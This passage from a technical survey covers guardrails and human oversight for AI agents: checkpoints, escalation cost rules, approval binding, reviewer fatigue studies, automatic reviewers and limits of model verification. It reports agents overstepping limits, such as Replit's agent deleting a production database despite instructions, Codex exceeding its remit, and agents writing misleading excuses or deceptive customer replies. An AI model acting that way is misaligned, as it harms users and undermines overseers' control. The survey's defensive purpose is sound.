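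EditOK(*x*, *x*′) ∧ Allowed(*x*′)

A repair must preserve what the user wanted and produce a call that the policy permits. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, the tool repaired 88, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs changed the refund's destination to the original payment method. Lean proves that the new call is allowed, but a person has to define which changes preserve the user's intention. Sankar and colleagues ran the tool on recorded refusals after the tasks had ended, so they don't know whether the repairs would have helped the agents.

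Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, gives the agent a complete plan in advance and shows it the remaining steps, so after a refusal the agent can look there for a permitted alternative. The researchers compared it with an unguarded agent and three existing guardrails, including AgentSpec. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria achieved safe success on 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% under the best alternative.

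Separate tests on the airline tasks show that the plan and the monitor both matter. With a verified plan but no monitor, the agent using Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% without breaking a rule. Adding the monitor raised the share completed without breaking a rule to 62%.

Soteria broke no rules in any test, but this follows from its design, since its monitor and the scoring used the same formulas. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas while auditing the results. On longer tasks involving files and documents, the safe success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 18.6%. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task to $0.80, from $0.32 without a guardrail.

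Some models may need less help than others after a block. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that trusted guidance substantially improved safe completion for some models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every task with blocking alone.

### Checking actions against the user's request

An action can comply with all the company's rules and still be something the user didn't want. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a user's production database, although the user had told it not to make destructive changes without permission. That instruction was only in the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

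Batole and colleagues' RefineAct turns such a request into rules for that one task. A language model writes the user's goal and constraints in the logic language Prolog, then divides the goal into steps with preconditions and postconditions. During the run, a Prolog program checks each action and either approves it, approves it if the user confirms, returns it for revision, or rejects it.

The paper's example is the request "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." If the agent tries to transfer the money first, RefineAct returns the call with a message that the agent must check the balance. It then asks the user to confirm the transfer. But the precondition requires only that the agent *know* the balance, not that the balance exceed $1,000. With $600 in the account, the transfer would pass every automatic check, and only the user's confirmation could stop it.

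On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, RefineAct reduced the share of runs with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. Average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The verdicts on the 1,081 proposed actions were:

| Verdict | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Approve | 50.7% |
| Revise | 27.0% |
| Approve if the user confirms | 21.4% |
| Reject | 0.9% |

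Most problems were missing steps or steps in the wrong order. Within three attempts, agents corrected 68% of the actions returned for revision. The rate was 95% for software tasks, where the missing step was usually obvious, but 51% for smart-home devices and robots.

These results may overstate the effect of the checks, because some of the gain may come from better planning. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote the plans, while the comparison agent used the weaker GPT-4o mini and had no such plan. RefineAct also inserted the user's confirmations automatically, so the experiment measures how often the system would ask but not whether a real user would notice a mistake.

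### When asking a person is worth the cost

Asking about one action in five would be slow and expensive. A company can estimate when a question is worth its cost by comparing the expected losses from allowing, blocking and asking. Let

- *p* be the probability that the action leads to a violation,
- *L* the loss from a violation,
- *V* the value of the action if it is legitimate,
- *c* the cost of a review,
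- *q* the share of violations that the reviewer catches,
- *f* the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

Allowing the action costs *pL* on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*V*, because the company loses the value of the action whenever it was legitimate. Asking has three costs: the review itself, the violations that the reviewer misses and the legitimate actions that the reviewer rejects. Together they come to

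*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

Suppose a leaked record costs the company $10,000, a completed task is worth $200 and a review costs $5. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate actions. The table applies these figures to a low-risk action and to the two risks calculated earlier, which were 2.2% after the agent reads a record and 21.5% after it then calls an outside tool.

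| Risk | Allow | Block | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **$10** | $200 | $17 |
| 2.2% | $220 | $196 | **$59** |
| 21.5% | $2,150 | **$157** | $443 |

The 2.2% case goes to a person. In the 21.5% case, blocking is cheaper because the reviewer would miss one violation in five, which adds $430 to the expected cost of asking.

Setting the costs equal in pairs gives the range in which asking is cheapest:

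(*c* + *fV*) / (*qL* + *fV*) < *p* < ((1 − *f*)*V* − *c*) / ((1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*V*)

With these figures, the range is about 0.19% to 8.4%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of violations, the range shrinks to about 0.5% to 2.6%. The reviewer's catch rate therefore affects the decision as much as the agent's risk does, and a company has to measure it.

If the reviewer is poor enough, asking is never the cheapest option. It can be worthwhile only when

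*q* − *f* > *c*(1/*L* + 1/*V*)

The right-hand side is 2.55% here, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate actions has to catch more than about 7.6% of violations. A reviewer who rejects violations and legitimate actions at the same rate adds no information, so their review isn't worthwhile however little time or money it takes.

Other versions of the rule leave out some of these costs. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) assume that the person is always right and that the agent must either act or ask. They prove that the agent should then ask whenever its probability of being correct is below 1 − *c*/*L*. In the customer-service example, the agent should ask whenever its risk of being wrong is above 0.05%, about a quarter of the threshold for the imperfect reviewer.

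The dollar amounts here are illustrative, and some losses are hard to price. The rule applies only where the company accepts some risk. If an action would certainly break a rule that nobody may waive, the checkpoint blocks it no matter how valuable the task is.

### Irreversible actions and uncertain estimates

The loss *L* depends on whether the action can be undone. If the company could repair a violation for $300, allowing the action would be the cheapest option up to a risk of 6%, so the 2.2% case could go ahead without a review. The loss from an email containing a customer's record stays at the full $10,000 because nobody can retrieve the email.

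Some systems treat irreversibility as a separate reason to ask a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating if the agent's chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. Asking before every irreversible action is sensible when the company has no reliable estimate of the risk. But sending an email is irreversible, so a customer-service agent would need approval for each confirmation it sends.

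Waiting can also be better than asking immediately. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calls its threshold "myopic" because it compares asking now only with finishing the task without help. The cost rule above has the same weakness. In the customer-service model, the record can leak only after the agent calls the outside tool, which happens after one read in ten. If the checkpoint allows the read and blocks the run only after the agent calls the tool, the expected cost is 0.1 × $157, or about $16, compared with $59 for asking right after the read. The best time to ask or block is therefore the last moment before the damage becomes possible. If the tool call itself sent the record outside, the checkpoint would have to act before that call.

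The estimate of *p* may be unreliable, and the choice of response can depend on how a company handles that uncertainty. Suppose it has 30 test runs without a leak. The observed leak rate is zero, which favors allowing the action. The upper limit at 95% confidence is 9.5%, which favors blocking it. Adding one to both the number of leaks and the number of clean runs gives an estimate of 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which favors asking a person.

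For a single decision, only the average of the plausible risks matters, because each cost is linear in *p*. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The average is about 10%, so the checkpoint should block the action, at an expected cost of $180. If the company knew the correct risk, it would allow the action at 0.1% and block it at 20%, at an average cost of $85. Knowing the risk would therefore save an average of $95 per decision, which can justify a lot of testing. About 1,600 clean runs would bring the upper limit down to 0.19%, just low enough to stop asking a person.

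### When the agent fails to ask

A cost rule protects the company only if something applies it. Many systems let the model decide when to escalate, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ widely in how they decide. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted how cautious a model would be.

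The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Small errors can matter a great deal when violations are expensive. In the customer-service example, an agent that underestimated its risk by just over two percentage points would treat the 2.2% case as safe to allow.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating and gave it more time to reason, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected cost step by step raised its score to almost 100%, even on a task outside its training. But when the prompt no longer stated the likely accuracy, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it the arithmetic, which a checkpoint can do in one line of code, but not how to recognize its own mistakes.

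Models can also miss escalations that a policy requires. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested two small models on 166 profiles of new employees. The company's policy required human approval for 43 of them, such as those with sensitive access rights. Qwen2.5 escalated none of the 43, although its written assessments identified the higher risk. Llama 3.1 escalated all 43 but also escalated many cases that didn't need approval.

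Pacella and colleagues fixed the missed escalations with a floor. They ranked the possible decisions by strictness, and a program outside the model used the policy to calculate the minimum for each employee:

decision = max(model's choice, policy's minimum)

If the model chooses "enhanced" checks but the policy requires human approval, the case goes to a person. If the model chooses something stricter than the policy's minimum, its choice stands. With this rule in place, both models escalated all 43 cases, and Qwen2.5 escalated no cases unnecessarily.

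This result follows from the formula as long as the policy and the employee data are correct. If someone records a sensitive account as an ordinary one, the floor is too low and the case may never reach a person. The floor also doesn't stop a model from sending too many cases to a person, because taking the maximum can only make a decision stricter. To reduce unnecessary reviews, the company would also need a ceiling, with rules that identify cases safe enough to go ahead without approval.

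## What the reviewer sees, and what an approval covers

When a case goes to a reviewer, the checkpoint has to explain the action, wait for an answer, and carry out only what the reviewer approved. Suppose customer 17 has already received $450 in refunds, and the agent requests another $100 for a lost parcel. The new refund would break the $500 cap, but the finance manager may raise the cap for one customer.

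### From pause to resumption

The escalation takes six steps:

1. The checkpoint stops the refund before it reaches the payment provider.
2. It saves the trace, the exact request, the data the rules depend on and the version of the rules. The workflow can then resume from this point even if the agent's process restarts before the manager replies.
3. It shows the manager the proposed action, the rule at risk and the steps that would break the rule.
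4. The manager approves, edits or rejects the action.
5. The checkpoint records the decision together with what the manager saw.
6. It checks the action again, then either carries it out or tells the agent why it can't.

In step 3, the manager might see this:

```
Action:    refund $100 to customer 17 for order 8812
Rule:      refunds to one customer ≤ $500 + approved extra
Path:      $300 + $150 already paid, + $100 now = $550
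Needed:    $50 of extra allowance for customer 17
Evidence:  complaint; carrier status "lost" at 09:40
```

The checkpoint can fill in every line from its own records and the carrier's. The agent may add an explanation, but the manager shouldn't rely on it, because a model that has misread the complaint will also explain it wrongly, and one following an attacker's instruction may write a persuasive excuse.

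OpenShell, the sandbox described earlier, follows a similar sequence for network permissions. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when no rule allows a request, the sandbox denies it and returns the server, method and path. The agent then drafts a rule, such as one that lets a program write to the `docs` folder of a code repository, and a developer outside the sandbox reviews it. If the developer approves the rule, the sandbox loads it and the agent can retry its request. Otherwise, the agent receives the developer's reason and can propose a narrower rule. NVIDIA treats the structured rule as what the developer approves, and the agent's rationale only as supporting context.

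This kind of approval covers more than the request that prompted it. The agent may have needed to change only one page, but the rule lets it write to any file in the folder while the rule is in force. The finance manager's approval should cover a single refund and be usable only once.

The workflow must also define what happens if the reviewer never answers. For an irreversible action, a timeout should never count as approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a publishing workflow in which approval leads to publication, rejection leads to a separate step, and a timeout sends the case to a manager.

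### When the record changes after approval

Suppose the manager replies quickly, but the workflow takes a while to resume:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:40 | The carrier lists the parcel as lost, and the agent requests the refund |
| 10:00 | The manager approves $100 and raises the customer's cap by $50 |
| 10:20 | The parcel arrives, and the carrier changes its status to "delivered" |
| 10:30 | The workflow resumes |

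If the approval is only a log entry saying "manager approved", the agent could use it for any refund within the new cap. If it includes the customer, the order and the amount, the agent can't change those, but the $100 refund still goes through if the parcel has arrived since the approval. The checkpoint has to compare the evidence the manager saw with the current record to detect that change.

The refund rule doesn't help here because it doesn't include parcels. But if an employee had refunded $50 by hand at 10:20, the total would be $500, and the guard would block the $100 refund because it would take the total past the new cap of $550. An invariant protects only against changes in the quantities it includes, so the approval has to cover any other facts the decision depended on.

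Slides on authorization from UT Austin describe a short approval procedure. The agent prepares an exact action from a snapshot of the data, and a person approves the action's digest, a short string computed from its contents. Before executing the action, the program checks that neither the action nor the snapshot has changed. Changing one digit of an amount in the action changes the digest.

Someone still has to choose what goes into the snapshot. If it contains the customer's whole record, a change to a newsletter preference cancels the approval and the manager has to decide again. If it omits the parcel's status, the mistaken refund goes through. The recheck also leaves a small gap, because the checkpoint can lock the company's own ledger while it pays but can't stop the carrier from updating the parcel's status a second after the check.

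### The four conditions of a guarded commit

Requiring approval doesn't stop an agent that can act without it. Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually merged it with their own login. Now the agent may have the login used to merge, so it can merge a change while a person is still reviewing it.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, therefore give the credential only to a trusted component, the commit adapter. Approvals go into a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. When the process begins, trusted software fixes the version of the policy and the part of the ledger that count for this action. The adapter then acts only if four conditions hold:

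1. The path that the workflow took contains the kind of approval that the policy requires for that path. Trusted software records the path, so the model can't invent it. If refunds for lost parcels need the finance manager, a supervisor's approval on the branch for damaged goods doesn't count.
2. The reviewer decided under the same policy version and the same part of the ledger that the software fixed at the start.
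3. The action is exactly the one in the approval. If the manager changes $100 to $80, the record contains digests of the original request, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the $80 version.
4. If the decision reuses an earlier one, the policy version and the relevant context must match, and the earlier reviewer's authority must still be valid. The system writes a new record that leads back to the original decision. If an automatic rule made the decision, the rule's own checks must have passed.

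The first condition goes further than Agentproof's search for missing human steps, because it also checks the path taken during the run.

In the parcel example, all four conditions would hold at 10:30, and the adapter would issue the refund. The request hasn't changed since 10:00, so its digest still matches. The design saves the evidence for later audits, but for a fresh human decision it doesn't compare that evidence with the live record. The company could make the status check part of the action, as in "refund $100 if the parcel's status is still 'lost'." The policy is also fixed at the start, so if the company tightens its refund rules at 10:15, this refund still goes ahead under the old ones unless someone cancels it.

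An approval also doesn't guarantee that the action succeeds. If the payment fails after the adapter has recorded the approval, the adapter retries with a key computed from that record, so the payment provider can recognize the repeat. Whether the customer gets exactly one refund depends on the adapter and the provider handling the key correctly.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the path check on 999 artificial plans, some with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step, and the check made no errors. They then replayed 271,035 recorded decisions to see how many reviews the system could skip by reusing earlier decisions and applying simple automatic rules.

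| Type of decision | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% |

For translations, reusing earlier decisions alone would have given a figure of about 32%. One automatic rule raised it to 42%. The rule approved short passages in low-risk subjects if they passed checks on terms and structure, but the recorded decision was different in about 63% of the cases it added. In many of the disagreements that the researchers could classify, a person had smoothed awkward wording that the checks couldn't detect. The researchers could trace the added disagreements to this rule because the ledger records the rule behind each decision.

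Another likely cause of the result for writing suggestions is that the system doesn't compare the suggestions themselves. It treats two cases as the same if the preceding text, prompt template and policy version match, so a writer's approval of one sentence can lead the system to approve a different one. An approval that the system will reuse needs as much care as an approval for a single action.

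These experiments used recorded decisions, which contained no proof of the reviewers' authority. The results show that a program can reconstruct the necessary records, but not that the design works better than existing approval systems. Meeting the four conditions shows only that an authorized person or rule approved the action, not that the decision was right.

### A review queue that stops the work

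Sterling's Agentic Redux deals with changing data by stopping all other activity during a review. Each invariant can return "pass", "reject" or "escalate". After an "escalate", the meta-agent queues the proposal for a person, whom Sterling calls the counselor. The proof assumes that nothing else happens until the counselor decides, so the decision always concerns the current state. This guarantee covers only the data inside the system, however, and the carrier could still deliver the parcel before the counselor decides.

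Stopping suits the drug-testing application, where everyone waits for the supervising doctor's decision about a patient. A company with hundreds of agents couldn't stop them all for one refund. It could lock only customer 17's account, because the cap applies to each customer separately, but it would have to prove that this narrower lock is enough.

The counselor has the authority to approve a state that breaks an invariant, but the decision must go into the log in the same format as the meta-agent's decisions. Sterling calls a counselor decision that preserves every invariant a Safe Counselor Commit. The earlier induction also covers the counselor's changes if every one is a Safe Counselor Commit.

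A single unsafe approval breaks the induction. Suppose the finance manager approves the $100 refund, but nobody records the extra $50 of allowance. The customer's total is now $550, but the formula still requires at most $500. The meta-agent tests every invariant on the whole new state. It would refuse or escalate even an unrelated confirmation email, because the state after the email would still contain the $550. If the approval also raises the allowance by $50, the invariant holds and work can continue. The review screen should include that change in the approval and warn the manager about any override that leaves an invariant false.

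### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

These designs need a person who reads the request before approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

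Anthropic's controlled study is stronger evidence. The company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the automatic reviewer that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether.

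| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a reviewer who catches 5% of violations and wrongly rejects 3% of legitimate actions isn't worth asking at any level of risk.

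Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions differed from ordinary work. The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on a live system because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, though Sistla and colleagues found in their tests that it blocks some.

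Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI. A sizable minority of users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any program without asking.

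OpenAI's alternative sends these requests to a second agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from its internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews the request, not what the sandbox permits.

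In artificial tests, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which Codex had overstepped on its own initiative and 99.3% of attacks through hidden instructions. But testers also found ways to mislead it, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say it shouldn't be treated as a security guarantee. In August 2026, NVIDIA researchers published a prototype that takes the same approach to permissions, with AI approving policy changes for long-running agents. Watson argues that human review of permissions doesn't work at the scale at which agents operate.

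An automatic reviewer can take over many of a person's decisions, but it is another learned model that makes errors. The checkpoint still has to enforce the invariants, whether a person or a model approves the action.

### Workflows with no human step

Many workflows take external actions without human review. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform where users connect language models to other services by drawing a graph. They detected a human step between the model and an external action, such as sending an email, in only 167 workflows (2.78%). In 1,592 workflows (26.52%), the model's output went straight to such an action, and in another 2,509 (41.80%) it passed only through automatic logic. Among the 4,268 workflows in which the researchers traced the model's output to an outside service, they detected a human step in 3.9%.

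The sample consists of templates that users chose to share, many of them probably examples or tutorials. A company that adapts a template may add an approval step, and private workflows may differ. The study also examines only how the workflows are designed, not what happens when they run. Some of these actions need no approval, such as saving a draft reply that a person will later read and send. The study can also overcount human-controlled workflows, because a single path through a human step is enough for a workflow to be classified as one, so it would include the complaints workflow in which late parcels bypass the supervisor.

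Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants but would not normally include a refund agent. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

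As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for many of those systems, until December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check which date now applies to its system. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company that requested approval for each tool call could still fail to comply if its reviewers approved everything out of habit.

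### Fewer reviews or more

Frequent confirmation is useful because the user knows things that no rule contains. For example, only the user may know that a transfer to Alice was meant for a different Alice. Automatic reviewers also miss some attacks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

But the evidence is against asking about every action. The testers' catch rate fell as prompts accumulated, and many users respond to constant prompts by granting broad permissions. A company gets more from its reviewers by asking them only about the cases the checkpoint can't settle.

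Asking less often is not enough, because even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The request also has to make the danger easy to see. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They seem to engage more with a proposal they can judge as a whole, though they may reject some plans simply because they prefer another approach. Anthropic's study did not compare ways of explaining a command. A manager who reads "$550, limit $500" will plausibly catch more mistakes than one who sees only the tool call, but these studies did not test that.

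A company can measure this with its own reviewers by adapting Anthropic's method. It can occasionally insert a request that breaks a rule, with the checkpoint set to block the action whatever the reviewer decides. Comparing results from two versions of the review screen would show whether the explanation helps. Comparing reviewers' answers to their first and fiftieth requests of the day would show how many requests one person can review before the answers stop being useful.

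## What cannot be verified when the agent is a learned model

The proofs about the checkpoint don't rely on facts about the model, so they don't cover what the model writes to a customer or why it prefers one permitted action to another. They also protect a company only if it keeps the checkpoint. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without a checkpoint. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to verify the model itself.

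### Bounding a network's output

A neural network is a function *f* made of many multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Verifying it means proving that every input in some region *X* produces an output with a required property ψ:

∀*x* ∈ *X*: ψ(*f*(*x*))

Suppose a tiny network suggests a refund from two inputs, the damage to an item (*x*₁) and the delay of the parcel (*x*₂), each between 0 and 1. It uses the common nonlinear step ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

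*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The output *y* is the refund in hundreds of dollars. The company wants a proof that the network never suggests more than $220.

The method that takes the least compute passes ranges through the network. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 2, so *h*₁ is at most 2. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 1, so *h*₂ is at most 1. Together these bounds give a limit of $300, which doesn't prove the rule. The limit is too high because *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ = 1, and *h*₂ reaches 1 only when *x*₂ = 0.

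A better method keeps track of how both terms depend on the same inputs. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Therefore

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

This lowers the limit to $250, which is still too high. The third method splits the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *y* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is less than 2. The network's output therefore never exceeds $200, and the rule holds.

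All three methods are sound, but only splitting is certain to reach an answer given enough time. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 40 of them can produce more than a trillion. Good verifiers can often, but not always, discard most cases early. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) cites a proof, from a paper on the verifier Reluplex, that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

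### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers compare network verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and networks of up to 138 million parameters. The largest network, VGGNet-16, classifies images, and the questions about it range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same maximum size. The tools attempt networks of these sizes, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool answered every question about it.

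Language models use a different design, the transformer, whose outputs are harder to bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that this is because the attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and applies a function called softmax. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers therefore uses networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of images correctly. Verifiers must determine whether a network's answer stays the same when each color value changes by at most 1/255.

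The largest language model in the BEAVER study has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 900,000 times as many as the larger of those transformers.

More hardware helps with only part of this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split one network across two processors and nearly halved the peak memory on each. But their method used simple ranges for some layers, and the bounds moved by more than 700 units on a deeper network. A second method kept the bounds identical and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. Neither method removes the exponential number of cases.

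The usual question, whether small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, also has no natural version for text. A slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but "refund the customer" and "don't refund the customer" differ by one word and require opposite actions. Checking every possible message is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰ messages of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. To avoid this, a verifier needs a set of inputs whose structure lets it analyze the whole set at once.

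A proof about a network can also fail to hold when the network runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the running network rounds its numbers. Rounding can decide whether an output close to the limit breaks the rule, so Ladner and colleagues put some counterexamples near the limit in a separate category.

### What BEAVER can bound

BEAVER fixes the prompt, so it does not have to cover every input. It then computes bounds on the probability that the model's response satisfies a rule.

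Suppose the prompt asks for a customer's private email address and the rule forbids revealing it. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, in which each branch adds a token and has the probability that the model assigns to it. After a few steps, the tree might contain:

| Response so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A complete refusal | 0.5 | satisfies the rule |
| A complete answer with the address | 0.2 | breaks the rule |
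| Unfinished responses | 0.3 | unresolved |

The probability of obeying the rule is between 0.5 and 0.8, because the unfinished responses could all break the rule or all obey it. BEAVER next extends the most likely unfinished response, which narrows the gap. The limits are valid at every step, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of extending responses one at a time resolves every response above a chosen probability with fewer calls to the model.

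They call a prompt "risky" if the model obeys the rule with a probability below 90%, and "safe" otherwise. The prompt above is already risky, because the upper limit is 80%. They tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. These counts are for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Task | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |

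Across the five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many prompts that risked toxic responses as sampling responses did within the same budget. Each prompt took about two minutes. This is progress because BEAVER gives guaranteed limits for models far larger than those in the verification competition.

However, the guarantee covers only responses of up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A single tool call in the Agent-C tests took hundreds of tokens. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next problem to solve.

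In a tool-using run, the prompt also changes after each call, because the tool's reply becomes part of the next prompt, and nobody knows in advance what that reply will contain. A bound on the first response doesn't cover the second unless someone verifies the model for every reply the tool could give. Even if each response in a run of 20 had a proven 90% chance of obeying the rule, whatever came before it, the proven chance that all 20 obey it would be only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

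A reasoning model can draft code that passes a security check and then give a risky final answer, so reviewing only its reasoning can miss the risk. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning that two such models wrote before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

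In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result about program checkers to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none have.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it leaks data. Suppose a program runs another program *P*, which sends nothing itself, and then emails out a customer's record. The record leaks exactly when *P* finishes. A perfect leak checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

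The theorem applies directly to an agent with a tool such as run_code, because the agent can write any program. A real computer has finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but it has far too many possible memory states to search. Wadhwa and colleagues face the same limit when they test for insecure code, so they look for a fixed list of dangerous patterns, which a program can always check for.

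Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs, and it allows a checker that sometimes returns "undecided". It doesn't apply to restricted workflows. The complaints workflow had at most 27 pairs of node and state, so a search always finishes. Cedar policies have no loops. The checkpoint can block a script's request for an outside connection when the script makes it, so there is no need to determine in advance whether the script will leak a record.

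The theorem also does not apply to a language model with a fixed limit on its prompt and response, since it has finitely many possible inputs and outputs. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check them.

### Harms with no formal definition

Suppose a company owes a customer $80, and its agent writes, "Refunds can take 30 days, so most people prefer our $40 voucher." Both statements may be true. If the customer accepts the voucher, they lose $40, even though the agent has made no forbidden tool call.

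*AgentVerify* (2026), a system for checking agents' traces, includes a rule against deceptive replies in its library of 23 templates. In the notation used earlier, it is

□ ¬(query ∧ deceptive)

A program can check this formula only if something else decides whether a reply is deceptive. That decision might depend on what the agent knew, what the customer would infer and which facts the agent left out. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and deception from their proofs.

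A classifier can supply the missing value. In BEAVER's toxicity test, for example, a response breaks the rule if a trained classifier scores it at 0.5 or higher. The bound is then correct for the classifier's score, but it doesn't prove that people would find the response harmless.

Bad advice is even harder to rule out, because the same sentence can help one customer and harm another. The company can prove that narrower rules hold, such as that every message offering a voucher states the full refund owed. That rule would have helped in this case, but an agent can mislead a customer in ways that no such rule covers.

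### False reports and harmful combinations

Some harms are easy to define but depend on facts the checkpoint can't observe. The company wants refunds only for parcels that are lost. The checkpoint can enforce only

□ ∀*x*: (refund(*x*) → ◆reported_lost(*x*))

If a faulty scanner reports a delivered parcel as lost, the agent satisfies the formula, but the company pays for a loss that didn't happen. Requiring a second source, such as a delivery photo, makes the mistake less likely, but the photo is another report that could be wrong.

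Permitted actions can also do harm together. Suppose someone impersonates a customer and asks the agent to change the email address on the account, reset the password and move the balance to a gift card. Each request is routine, but in that order they let a thief take over the account. Once the company recognizes the pattern, it can write a rule that blocks gift cards for a week after the email address changes. A solver can also search for such sequences if someone has described the state to avoid. Combinations that nobody has considered remain difficult. With 20 tools, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, before counting different arguments.

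### Several agents and long plans

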